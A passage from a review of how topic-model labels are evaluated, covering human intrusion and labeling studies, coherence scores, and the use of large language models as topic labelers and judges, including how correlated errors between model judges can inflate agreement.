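In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to label topics and explain their reasoning. Each person saw the top 25 words of each of five topics. One topic from a programming forum began with "lock, thread, locking, transaction". One participant labeled it "Operating Systems", after a university course that had covered the subject, and another said it was about databases and concurrency control. Both labels are reasonable, because programmers use locks in both fields.

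People also used knowledge that did not fit the texts. One topic, from US Senate speeches of 2015 to 2017, included the words "russia", "ukraine" and "allies". A participant in 2024 labeled it "Ukraine and Russian Conflict" and explained the words by the current war, although Hingmire and colleagues had told participants when the senators gave the speeches. The label is not absurd, because Russia had already annexed Crimea by then, but the speeches could not have been about the 2022 invasion, and an intrusion test would not reveal this mistake.

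The human tests are also imprecise. Prouteau and colleagues had five people do each puzzle, far fewer than the 25 needed according to the 2021 simulations. They warn that many of their confidence intervals are wide, and they could not tell whether people generally prefer models with fewer topics. The gap between BERTopic and Top2Vec is large enough to take seriously, but the ranking of the models between them is too uncertain to rely on.

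A small sample is a less likely explanation for why Doogan and Buntine found no correlations. They had 130 topics for each combination of model and data, enough for a true correlation of 0.3 to be statistically significant more than 90% of the time. Their measure of whether people could label a topic ran only from 0 to 4. Such a coarse scale would weaken any correlation, but probably not enough to hide one as strong as those from before 2015.

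Ratings and word intrusion favoured different models in 2021, which weak tests also can't explain. The two tasks partly measure different things, so a coherence score could not match both perfectly, even with many more participants.

### Scores as a rough filter

Coherence scores are still useful for deciding which topics to check first, but they are too unreliable for deciding which ones to trust. All the correlations that Hoyle and colleagues found in 2021 were positive and statistically significant. If NPMI and human ratings are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.45, about the middle of what they found for ratings with counts from Wikipedia, then about 65% of the topics in the better half by NPMI would also be in the better half by human rating, compared with 50% for a random choice. With the correlation of 0.75 from 2013, it would be 77%.

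Scores are also cheap. Hoyle and colleagues paid $2,085, including the pilot, for surveys covering 300 topics. That is affordable for a final comparison of a few models, but not for each of the 164 combinations of settings they tried. A researcher can use scores to rule out the worst settings, then have people who know the texts judge the remaining models. It makes sense to keep several kinds of model for that final comparison, since the highest-scoring one may just have the most obscure words.

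Doogan and Buntine also expect coherence scores to remain important in practice, and they recommend counting co-occurrences in texts that suit the collection, such as Australian news for Australian tweets. That advice may not apply everywhere, because in the 2021 study, scores based on Wikipedia counts agreed best with human judgments even for topics from the *New York Times*. According to *TopiCLEAR*, tuning a score's settings can substantially improve its agreement with people, but this requires some human judgments.

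A low score for a single topic is a reason to read its documents before deleting it. An NPMI cut-off of 0.15 would have removed the topic about New York's city government, even though every participant found the intruder in it, and would have kept the list of abbreviations from earnings reports.

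## Testing whether a name is right, 2013 to 2025

Someone who has labeled a topic can check whether its top words belong together, whether other people agree on the name, and whether a person who knows only the name can tell which documents the model has assigned to the topic. Word intrusion and coherence scores address only the first question and don't involve a name.

The answers can differ for the same topic. *PROXANN* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) describes a topic from Wikipedia articles with the top words "breed, horses, horse, breeds, arabian, dogs, dog, bred". The words clearly belong together, and most people who saw them with some of the articles wrote a name like "animal breeds". The topic had its full weight of 1.00 in the article on the Clumber Spaniel but only 0.34 in the article on the Field Spaniel, another breed of dog, although people rated the Field Spaniel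 article 4.57 out of 5 for how well it fit their category. A researcher who used these weights to measure Wikipedia's coverage of animal breeds would underestimate it.

### Topics as measurements

The question about documents matters most to social scientists, who often use topics as measurements, for example to compare how much different groups of politicians talk about a subject. Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021), in *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, fitted a model to US senators' Facebook posts. One topic had the top words "health, care, access, affordable, services, coverage, healthcare, medicaid, mental, medicare". None of these words is specific to reproductive rights, but after also reading fifty of the posts, they labeled the topic "Healthcare/Reproductive Rights". They point out that female legislators talking more about healthcare would mean something very different from their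 talking more about reproductive rights.

Grimmer and Stewart (2013), in *Text as Data*, a guide for political scientists, warned that automated methods make it much cheaper to analyse large collections but are no substitute for careful thought. Their advice was to "validate, validate, validate". According to Ying and colleagues, early researchers in political science validated topics by fitting several models, reading many documents, and then testing what the topics implied. The researchers checked whether a topic responded to outside events, agreed with other measures of the same thing, and was useful for testing hypotheses. One study of press releases showed that senators wrote more about the subjects of the committees they chaired. If the chair of the agriculture committee had not used a topic labelled agriculture more than other senators did, the label would probably have been wrong.

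Such checks later became rare in published papers. Ying and colleagues reviewed 20 articles that mentioned topic models in three leading political science journals between January 2018 and January 2021. Nineteen printed top words for at least some topics, and more than half gave no other evidence of what the topics meant. Only five reported a check designed for the study, and one of those compared just two of its 450 topics with outside events. The researchers may have done more checking than they reported, but readers could not assess it.

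Word lists alone are often ambiguous. In one article, the word stems for a topic about the European debt crisis included "eurozone", "currenc" and "greec", but also "auster" and "deficit", which seemed to fit two of the article's other topics better.

### Finding the wrong label

Ying and colleagues wanted tests that would work for most text collections and take no more than an afternoon. They used 163,642 Facebook posts and five topic models, two of which they expected to be bad. One had 10 topics but only one round of fitting, and the other had 500 topics, far too many for such short texts. The other three models had 10, 50 and 100 topics.

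To test whether the words belonged together, they first tried versions of word intrusion and topic intrusion, but these were often too hard for the online workers. In the replacement task, people see four sets of four words. Three sets come from one topic, such as "judge, supreme, rights, legal", and the fourth comes from another, such as "serve, veterans, overseas, fight". People found the intruding set nearly 85% of the time for the 100-topic model. The results also ranked the five models consistently with held-out likelihood, which seems to contradict the 2009 findings. But two of the models were bad by design, which makes agreement easier.

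The researchers chose twenty topics from the 100-topic model to label, ten on domestic policy and ten on international or military affairs. They wrote one set of labels after reading each topic's words and the posts. Research assistants wrote another set from the words alone. The assistants used "Working Class" for the topic the researchers called "Equal Pay for Women", "Economy" for "Student Loan/Debt", and "Military Affairs" for "Military Sexual Assault".

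In *label intrusion*, a person reads a post and picks the least related of four labels. Three labels belong to the domestic topics with the most weight in that post, and the fourth belongs to a different topic. In the *optimal label* task, the person picks the label that best describes the post, and only one of the four belongs to the post's main topic. Random guessing is right 25% of the time in either task. All the posts were about domestic policy, but the wrong labels could come from either group of topics. The table shows how often people chose correctly.

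| Task | Subject of the wrong labels | Researchers' labels | Assistants' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label intrusion | Domestic policy | 70% | 49% |
| Label intrusion | International or military affairs | 93% | 94% |
| Optimal label | Domestic policy | 79% | 72% |
| Optimal label | International or military affairs | 96% | 92% |

Label intrusion could not distinguish the careful labels from the hasty ones when the intruder came from international or military affairs. A post on student loans obviously fits "Economy" better than "Islamic Extremists". Choosing between "Economy" and "Banking" is much harder, and the assistants' labels did far worse with intruders like that. Label intrusion therefore tests whether a label distinguishes its topic from the others in the model, a question that evaluations of automatic labelers had mostly ignored since 2007.

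Even with the researchers' own labels, people missed 30% of the domestic intruders. Ying and colleagues conclude that the labels are good enough to separate domestic from foreign policy, but advise caution with finer distinctions. A wrong answer may mean that the label is poor, that the model gave the post the wrong topic, or that two accurate labels overlap, as "Government Shutdown/Congressional Budget" and "Deficits/Debt/Budget" nearly do. The results probably make the model as a whole look better than it is, because the researchers picked topics that they all found coherent and had labeled most consistently.

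They advise against letting online workers choose the labels. People who judge labels against a single post may prefer one that fits that post closely, even if the topic is much broader.

### What people see when they write a label

The assistants had only words to work with, so a better display might have helped them. Smith and colleagues tested this in 2017 with a plain word list, a list with bars showing each word's probability, a word cloud, and a network graph that linked words that often appeared next to each other. Each display showed 5, 10 or 20 words. 589 people wrote 3,212 labels, and other people voted for the best and worst.

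People wrote labels of similar quality with the different displays, but with 20 words they took 52 seconds on average to label a topic from the plain list and 78 seconds from the network graph. They were somewhat more confident about topics with higher coherence scores (a correlation of 0.32), but they did not label them significantly faster. Smith and colleagues suggest that people also give up quickly when they have no idea what a topic is about.

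Most labels (71%) contained at least one word from the display, most often one near the top of the ranking. People also used outside knowledge. For example, almost everyone labeled "open, second, final, won, williams" as tennis, which requires knowing something about Serena Williams and the US Open.

The voters preferred short, general labels, such as "baseball" over the automatic label "major league baseball on fox". They saw the titles of ten documents, while the people who preferred specific labels in the study of Facebook posts saw only one document, so the difference may come from how much of the topic each group saw. The voters also never had to tell one topic from another, so they had no reason to avoid labels that were too general. For example, "baseball" would have fit both topics if the model had contained two about baseball.

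A label can also be useful simply by helping people find documents. Aletras, Baldwin and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Topic Representations for Exploring Document Collections*, tested this with 100,000 Reuters news articles. They fitted 100 topics and removed 16 that were hard to interpret. Participants had three minutes to find articles on each of 20 subjects, such as travel and tourism. They first picked the topics that looked relevant, then picked articles from those topics. One version of the search program showed each topic as its top ten words, another as a label from the 2011 Wikipedia labeler, and a third as an image.

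The automatic text labels were easier to interpret than the word lists or the images, and the articles people found with them were about as likely to be relevant as those found with word lists. But the test was lenient. People could read the articles before choosing, so they could recover from a misleading label. The share of chosen articles that were relevant also doesn't reflect any that people missed because a label led them to skip the right topic. For example, the labeler chose "Federal Bureau of Investigation" for a topic that began with "report, investigation, officials, information" and had "fbi" in tenth place. Someone looking for news of a parliamentary inquiry would probably have skipped this topic.

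### Why people choose different names

Hingmire and colleagues studied how people choose a name for a topic from its word list. Twelve of their 36 participants had experience with language processing and labeled topics from research papers in that field. Ten had experience with software design and labeled topics from a programming forum, and fourteen labeled topics from Senate speeches. The participants gave reasons for 180 labels in total.

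The researchers attribute many of the differences to *anchoring and adjustment*, a mental shortcut in which people start from an initial idea and adjust it, often too little. With a topic, they start from a few words that stand out and interpret the rest to fit. One Senate topic began with "freedom", "religious" and "american", and included "cuba", "war" and "cuban" further down. One participant started from the first two words, labeled the topic "Religious Freedom in American Government", and wasn't sure that the Cuban words belonged. Another started from the Cuban words, labeled it "Spanish-American War", and thought "religion" and "faith" didn't fit.

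What stands out depends partly on *availability*, or how easily something comes to mind, and so on a person's background. One participant easily recognised a topic about large language models, but labelled a topic about parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences) only "linguistic". Another, who had used a parser before, labelled the parsing topic "parser", and a third guessed "data", thinking of data structures.

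Some people relied on stereotypes. One participant gave the label "African Aid" to a topic that included "zika", "ebola" and "planned parenthood", because they associated such words with Africa. But Planned Parenthood is an American organisation, and the speeches dated from the Zika epidemic in the Americas.

Word order mattered to some participants. One chose "Logical entailment" for a topic that began with "logical" and "entailment", and might have chosen the name of a related research field if that had come first. Another said the order made little difference.

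This evidence comes from people's own accounts of why they chose a name, which they don't always know. One researcher sorted those accounts into themes. The effect of word order, at least, also appeared in the 2010 study of best topic words.

Participants also rated ten statements about each of the 15 topics. The more they wanted to see a topic's documents, the less they expected others to interpret the topic the same way (a correlation of −0.90 across topics). So people seem to have some sense of when a word list is not enough, although these ratings don't measure whether they actually disagreed about the topics.

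Hingmire and colleagues don't consider disagreement a fault in itself. A topic may make sense to two people who name it differently, and for a collection of poems, a researcher may want a range of interpretations. For laws or health records, they accept that consistency may be necessary. They propose that researchers publish a *topic card* recording who labeled a topic, their background and their reasons. The card would help readers judge a label, but anyone using the topic as a measurement would still have to show that the name fits the documents.

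### Applying a name to new documents

Two people can also write different names and mean much the same thing. Hoyle and colleagues therefore compared how people applied their names to documents. Their procedure imitates the way researchers develop categories by hand:

1. A person reads seven documents in which a topic has a high weight, together with its 15 top words, and writes a label for the category they suggest.
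2. The person reads seven other documents, one at a time, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each fits that category. The topic's weight in these documents ranges from high to nearly zero.
3. The person ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

The first step uses a sample of documents with high weights, because the top ones alone can make a topic look too narrow. For example, the top documents for a gun control topic might all be about banning one type of rifle.

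The researchers then compared people's answers with the topic's weights. The table shows the second step for a topic about baseball. The last column gives the ratings from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model that did the same task.

| Wikipedia article | Topic's weight | Average rating by people | Rating by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Lieber (baseball) | 0.74 | 5.00 | 3.97 |
| Johnny Evers (baseball) | 0.61 | 5.00 | 4.37 |
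| Bobo Holloman (baseball) | 0.49 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| Barry Bonds (baseball) | 0.37 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Anthony Davis (basketball) | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1879 Navy Midshipmen (football) | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edge (wrestling) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The measure of agreement is *Kendall's τ* (tau), which is 1 if two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Seven articles form 21 pairs. In 14 of these, the article with the higher weight also has the higher rating from people, and in the other 7 the ratings are tied. The version of τ that corrects for ties gives 14 / √(21 × 14), or 0.82, so τ can be well below 1 even when no pair is in the wrong order.

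The three people who judged this topic labeled it "Former MLB players" (MLB is Major League Baseball), "American baseball league" and "Professional baseball facts and figures". The names differ in scope, but people applied them almost identically. These seven articles could hardly have shown a difference, because all four baseball articles are about former Major League players. An article about a stadium would have fit "Professional baseball facts and figures" but not "Former MLB players".

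People agreed much less on a topic, drawn from US bills, whose first words were "student, school, students, education". Their labels included "K-12 federal education legislation", "High School Student Initiative" and "Educational reform and students' welfare". A bill on community colleges got an average rating of 2.5, but individual ratings varied widely. People disagreed about what the category covered, even though its top words clearly belong together.

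### Agreement between people, and the best models

Hoyle and colleagues tested LDA, BERTopic and the contextualized topic model, a neural model that uses document embeddings. They fitted each model separately to 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 bill summaries, with 50 topics each time. They took eight topics from each of the six fitted models, matching them by subject across the three kinds of model. They recruited at least four people per topic and kept at least three after removing careless answers. The table shows how well people agreed, measured by Krippendorff's α (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement).

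| Source of the topics | Wikipedia, ratings | Wikipedia, rankings | Bills, ratings | Bills, rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Contextualized topic model | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Existing Wikipedia categories | 0.80 | 0.86 | – | – |

The last row comes from a pilot study with six groups of articles that already shared a category. People agreed closely about these, so the lower figures for Wikipedia topics are probably due to unclear topics rather than unclear instructions. There was no such comparison for the bills, which also require more background knowledge. People were instructed to give the answers that most others would agree with and offered a bonus for doing so, which may have raised agreement a little.

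On Wikipedia, people's judgments matched LDA's weights best, followed by those of the contextualized topic model and BERTopic. On the bills, they matched the contextualized topic model's weights best. Eight topics per model are too few for a precise ranking, but the results give no reason to expect the newer models to produce better topics.

BERTopic ranks low partly because of the measure used. It sorts documents into groups and only approximates topic weights. In another comparison, the researchers ignored the exact weights and checked only whether a topic was a document's main one and whether people had rated the document 4 or 5. By this measure, BERTopic's results tended to match people's ratings better than the other models' did. A topic like the one about animal breeds may therefore be good enough for sorting articles, even if its weights are poor measurements.

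### Language models in place of people

Hoyle and colleagues gave the same tasks to six language models from 2024 and 2025. For the ranking, they showed each model two documents at a time, in both orders, to cancel out any preference for one position. They then estimated the probability that a model's answers were at least as close to other people's answers as a randomly chosen person's were. Each person had judged only seven documents, so for this test the researchers had to combine several people's answers into artificial annotators.

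For GPT-4o mini, the probability was 56% for ratings and 68% for rankings on Wikipedia, and 65% for ratings and 71% for rankings on the bills. Four of the other models did roughly as well. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two smallest models, ranged from 22% to 53%.

A small difference in the name could still change the ratings. GPT-4o mini labeled the baseball topic "Major League Baseball Players and Achievements" and rated Barry Bonds 5.00 but Bobo Holloman, a less prominent player, 3.22. People gave both players the top rating.

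The language models were less successful at telling good topics from bad ones. The researchers ranked the topics by how well their weights matched a language model's judgments, and again by how well they matched people's. For GPT-4o mini, the rank correlation (τ) between the two rankings was only 0.22 to 0.31. This was similar to a single person's result (0.09 to 0.41) and better than NPMI's (−0.18 to 0.01).

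A single annotator also can't reveal disagreement, which Hoyle and colleagues consider a strong sign of a poor topic. They ran each language model five times but averaged its answers. Even without averaging, five runs of one model would probably not differ the way people did over the programming topic about locks and threads.

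## Large language models as labelers and judges, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, a researcher could give a large language model a topic's top words and get a label within seconds. *Mind the Gap* (2025) puts the cost of labeling 50 to 100 topics with OpenAI's GPT-4o at under $10. Researchers also began using these models as judges, in place of the people who had rated topics and looked for intruders. The same model, or two similar ones, can now write a label and check it, so the check may miss a mistake in the label.

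### What the labeler sees

The simplest prompts give the model only a topic's top words. *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026), a study of cybercrime sites, gave Meta's Llama model a list of words and asked for a label of at most four words, with no explanation. The prompt did not offer "no clear topic" as an answer. The neural network of 2020 also lacked this option, but its worst labels, such as "the" and "and", were obviously wrong. A modern language model usually produces a plausible label even when the words have no clear topic.

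Other prompts include material from the documents. In *TopicTag*, Wanna, Solovyev and colleagues (2024) labeled 28 topics from over 34,000 abstracts about knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items. They tuned their prompts on seven topics and tested them on the other 21. The best prompt contained some of the topic's top words, along with titles and words sampled from its leading documents. In it, they asked the model to make four guesses from the document information, refine them using the top words, and choose one.

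Seven of the researchers rated about 160 labels from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 3.19 for a small Mistral model to 3.78 for Llama 3 8B. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did no better than Llama 3 8B, but Wanna and colleagues had spent less time tuning prompts for them. Llama 3 8B gave the label "Construction Project Management" to a topic that experts had called "Knowledge Base Construction". The label looks good out of context, but the model apparently took "construction" in its everyday sense.

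The ratings also cast doubt on BERTScore, which Alokaili and colleagues had used in 2020 to score their generated labels. It explained only 4% to 16% of the variance in the ratings.

The choice of documents can change a topic's label completely. In *Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling* (Khandelwal, 2025), GPT-3.5 summarized each document and then labeled each topic from about ten summaries. The table shows the labels for two BBC news topics under four ways of choosing the summaries.

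| Summaries shown to the labeler | First topic | Second topic |
|---|---|---|
| Those sharing most words with the topic's top words | Clean Competition Initiative | Rising from Disaster: Economic Impact of Natural Disasters |
| Those most similar to the topic's other documents | Sprinters' Drug Test Dilemma | Global Manufacturing Cost Reduction |
| Random ones from the largest subtopic | Doping Bans in Professional Tennis | Legal Professionals Against Indefinite Detention |
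| One from each subtopic | Controversial Drug Test Results: Koubek's Appeal | UK Economic Slowdown Forecasted |

The labels for the first topic differ in scope, but all fit articles about drugs in sport. The labels for the second have so little in common that the topic is probably a mixture. Someone who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect a mixture, so labeling a topic several times from different documents is worthwhile. Khandelwal also scored the labels by the similarity of their embeddings to those of the documents, but did not compare the scores with human judgments.

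### Comparisons with human labels

*LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (Janssens et al., 2025) cites a study in which raters often preferred ChatGPT's topic labels to human-written ones. But a rater can prefer a label for its phrasing even if it is less accurate.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) compared how two people and a language model separately sorted 100 requests for advice into seven broad topics. The two people agreed on 76 requests, and the model gave the same answer for 57 of those. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.72 between the two people and about 0.1 lower between the model and either person. The model was good at recognising the well-defined topics but poor with the category "Other", on which the people also disagreed.

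In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found and named the topics in readers' comments on translations itself, rather than assigning them from a fixed list. It did not see the categories that people had developed for the same comments. It produced 24 topics on translation quality, compared with 29 from people, and 15 on how readers recognised AI translations, compared with 10 from people.

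The researchers ran the model ten times and kept the most typical list. They compared topics by Jaccard similarity, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them. For translation quality, even the most typical run had an average similarity of only 0.57 to the other nine. Two topics with 100 comments each would have that similarity if they shared about 72 comments. The topics therefore varied noticeably from run to run, even with a 2026 model.

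### Names first, documents second

*TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) reversed the usual order by naming topics before grouping documents under them. The program starts with a few example topics, each with a label and a one-sentence description. A language model then reads a sample of about 1,000 documents one at a time, and either assigns each document to an existing topic or adds a new one. The program has the model merge near-duplicate topics and drops rare ones. A model then assigns the remaining documents to topics and quotes each document to support its choice.

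TopicGPT gives each topic a name, so nobody has to name a list of words afterwards. For an article on the Grant Park Music Festival in Chicago, it chose "Music & Performing Arts", while LDA's main topic was "city, building, area, new, park". TopicGPT also supports its choice with a quotation from the article. This lets a reader check the choice quickly, although a real quotation can still support the wrong topic.

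Pham and colleagues compared the groups of documents with existing human categories. Their main measure, harmonic mean purity, matches each category with the topic that fits it best. Suppose a category has 100 articles, its best topic has 80, and they share 60. Then 75% of the topic belongs to the category and the topic covers 60% of the category, so the score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.67. Averaged over the categories, TopicGPT scored 0.74 on Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.64 for LDA. On summaries of US congressional bills, the scores were 0.57 and 0.52. GPT-4 had almost certainly seen Wikipedia in training, which may have raised TopicGPT's score there.

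Three people also checked whether each topic corresponded to a human category. They judged 30% of TopicGPT's final 22 Wikipedia topics to be too broad, too narrow, repeated or missing, compared with 62% of LDA's 31. Before the program merged and removed topics, TopicGPT also had 31, and 40% of them had these problems, so the cleanup accounted for 10 points of the 32-point difference. For 79 topics from the bills, the rates were 70% for TopicGPT and 80% for LDA.

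The names depend on incidental choices. When Pham and colleagues shuffled the sampled bills, the program produced 118 topics instead of 79. The groups of documents changed less. Their purity relative to the original run was 0.70, slightly above the 0.64 between repeated runs of LDA.

*Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) points out that coherence scores don't apply to topics without word lists. Evaluating such topics means checking which texts were assigned to them. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) used TopicGPT to sort programming questions into 22 topics, then had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google judge whether each assigned topic was present. An inspection of disputed assignments found 43 real errors, 10 false alarms, and 37 questions that reasonably fit several topics. Assignments to narrow topics such as "Cryptography"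 always passed, but only half of those to the broad topic "Contract Architecture and Upgradeability" did.

### Finding the odd conversation

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, tested TopicGPT's groups with people. They studied 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. Of these users, 237 donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions. Llama 3 70B summarized each session, and TopicGPT, running on GPT-4o, sorted the summaries into topics such as "Emotional and Social Support".

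The test was an intrusion test that used documents instead of words. Annotators saw five summaries from one topic and one from another, and picked the one that didn't belong. They chose correctly 93.3% of the time for the chat topics, 96.7% for users' descriptions of how chatbots had affected them, and 97.6% for chats grouped by how much users disclosed about themselves. They agreed closely with each other, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.83, 0.92 and 0.94.

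These scores are much higher than is usual for word intrusion, and people saw content instead of isolated words. But the summaries may have made the task easier, because Llama tended to use stock phrases. All three published examples from the romance topic begin "The user interacts with the chatbot as a romantic partner". In a separate check, annotators agreed with 97% of the summaries, so the wording was probably accurate, but it made sessions look more alike than the original chats would have.

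The choice of intruder matters as well. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), GPT-4.1 had to pick out the intruder among five sentences. It succeeded 94.6% of the time when the other four were typical of their group and the intruder was chosen at random. For the same groups, it succeeded 72.4% of the time when the four were chosen at random and the intruder came from close by.

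As in the earlier intrusion tests, Zhang and colleagues' annotators did not need the topics' names.

### Language models as judges

In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the same rating and word-intrusion tasks that people had done for the 300 topics in Hoyle and colleagues' 2021 study. The table shows the rank correlations with people's results. The figures for NPMI and C_V use the best-performing settings, which favours those two metrics.

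| Task | Texts | NPMI | C_V | ChatGPT | Between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | *New York Times* | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Rating | Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Intrusion | *New York Times* | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Intrusion | Wikipedia | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

ChatGPT's ratings matched people's ratings clearly better than the older coherence scores did. On Wikipedia, they agreed with people's ratings about as closely as different groups of people agreed with each other. On the intrusion test, ChatGPT matched people's results no better than the older scores did. It found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they often succeeded on different topics, so comparing only the success rates would make ChatGPT look like an excellent substitute for people.

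High ratings for a topic model's words also did not mean that it grouped documents well. Stammbach and colleagues fitted LDA with 20 to 400 topics and compared the results with human categories. For the bills, ChatGPT's word ratings were highest with 100 topics, although 20 matched the categories best. They then had ChatGPT label each topic's ten leading documents separately and measured how often the labels agreed, which led them to the correct choice of 20. People found 94% of 180 such labels reasonable.

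*LLM Reading Tea Leaves* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extended the judging to documents. A small Llama model reads a document and suggests five keywords. The topic model supplies its ten most probable words for the same document, given the document's topics. The simplest score divides the number of shared words by the total length of the two lists.

One of their documents asks about formatting a magneto-optical disc. Llama suggested "formatting", "magneto-optical", "driver", "disc" and "incompatible". A neural topic model's ten words included "driver" and "disc", so it scored 2/15, or 0.13. LDA's words included "drive" and "disk" but no exact matches, so it scored 0. To avoid penalising spelling variants and synonyms, other versions of the score compare the words' meanings using WordNet or embeddings.

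On a collection with human keywords, scores based on Llama's keywords correlated at 0.50 to 0.68 with scores based on the human keywords. Newer neural models showed little improvement over LDA. The score helps detect topics assigned to the wrong documents. But, as Hoyle and colleagues objected in 2025, it doesn't measure whether a topic is coherent, and a model could score well with topics that nobody can name.

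Later researchers used the 2023 tasks, but not always with human judges for comparison. Adhya and Sanyal (2025) introduced a topic model in *S2WTM* and used GPT-4's ratings as a proxy for human judgment. Their model got the best average rating, 2.7 out of 3. They also manually checked three topics per model themselves. In *Improving Topic Modeling by Distilling Soft Labels from Language Models* (2026), one existing model had the highest C_V of eight on programming questions, at 0.377, but the lowest rating from a language model, at 1.93. Without human judgments, we can't tell which measure was right.

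*Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) applied both of the 2023 tasks to three collections, with 90 fitted models for each. The correlation between a model's average rating and its intrusion accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.68. These correlations are fairly low for averages over whole models, so the two tasks still seem to measure partly different things.

Current models are far more capable than the ChatGPT of 2023, and in some judging tasks they match people well. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 models with human judges on general judging tasks. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 also passed a stricter test of agreement. A judge that rates everything one point too high can correlate perfectly with people and still approve too much. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that Claude and GPT-5.1 gave higher overall ratings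 than people did when judging explanations of what parts of neural networks do.

### When labeler and judge share a mistake

One of the worst Wikipedia topics in the 2015 study by Röder and colleagues was "mark, paul, heart, take, read, harrison, follow, become, know, include". A language model could label it "The Beatles" because of "paul" and "harrison". A similar model used as a judge would have learned the same association and might well rate the label as correct. People make this kind of mistake too, but those with different backgrounds tend to base their labels on different words, so their disagreement reveals the problem.

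In an invented example, a labeler gets 80 of 100 labels right, and a judge approves 72 of those 80. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the labeler's, it might also approve 4 of the 20 wrong labels, so about 5% of the 76 approved labels are wrong. If the judge instead shares the labeler's mistake on 10 of the wrong labels, it might approve those 10 and 2 others. The approval rate then rises from 76% to 84% because the judge misses more mistakes, and about 14% of the approved labels are wrong.

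Some methods use the same model to name a topic and to judge it. *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics* (2023) prompts a chatbot to give a topic a one-word name and then list the words that don't fit that name. The topic's score is 1 − |I|/m, where |I| is the number of listed words and m is the number of words in the topic. For example, if the topic is "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis" and the chatbot names it "politics" and lists "taxis", the score is 0.8. But a vague name like "society" could cover all five words and raise the score to 1, so the method can reward a less useful name.

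There is also some direct evidence that a language model's associations can displace what is in the texts. *Neural Topic Modeling with Large Language Models in the Loop* (2024) used a language model's labels to adjust topics during training, giving more weight to labels the model was more confident in. When the researchers asked the model how confident it was, coherence rose the most, but the topics moved towards the model's general knowledge and matched the documents less well. Measuring confidence by word intrusion, or by the probabilities the model gave to the words of its label, worked better.

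Hingmire and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the topic on parsing that their participants had variously labeled "parser", "linguistic" and "data". GPT-3.5 gave it average ratings of 2.8 and 3.0 out of 3, although the participants agreed poorly on how to interpret it. The topic's words probably are closely related, so the ratings are reasonable, but they don't show that readers will understand the topic differently.

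The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from judging tasks that don't involve topics. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overestimates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. The effect is strongest for models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Better models will presumably make fewer labeling mistakes, but a second model may be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

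Using judges from several companies helps only partly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated measurements gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

In up to 28% of comparisons, the difference between two systems was significant only when the analysis ignored these shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judging model, and more expensive versions did not remove them. The size of the effect for topic labels is unknown, but there is no obvious reason to expect it to be smaller, since a judge has little information about a topic besides its top words.

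### Controls that can expose shared mistakes

The easiest control is to include topics that should not get a name. A researcher can shuffle top words among topics, send the lists through the same labeler and judge, and allow "no clear topic" as an answer. If the judge approves labels for half of the shuffled topics, its approval of a real topic's label is weak evidence that the label fits. Completely random lists may be too easy to reject. A harder version, based on the word-mixing test by Prouteau and colleagues, could combine the top words of two similar topics.

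The judge needs a similar control. *T5Score* (2024) includes a prompt for rewriting clear topic titles to hide the theme while keeping them short and readable. A judge that rates the rewritten titles highly is responding to their style.

Held-out documents test whether a name works outside the examples it came from. The labeler sees some of a topic's documents, and a judge who has only the name must then pick out others from a mixed set. The set should include documents from neighbouring topics, since vague names pass easily otherwise. *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* (2025) used a method close to this. It reclassified 1,519 papers using the themes a language model had written for groups of them, and kept a theme if at least 60% of its group was assigned to it again. "Material Science" had the highest share, at 91.6%, but it was assigned 203 papers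 in all, and its original group had only 154. Measuring only the share of the original group that is recovered therefore favours broad names.

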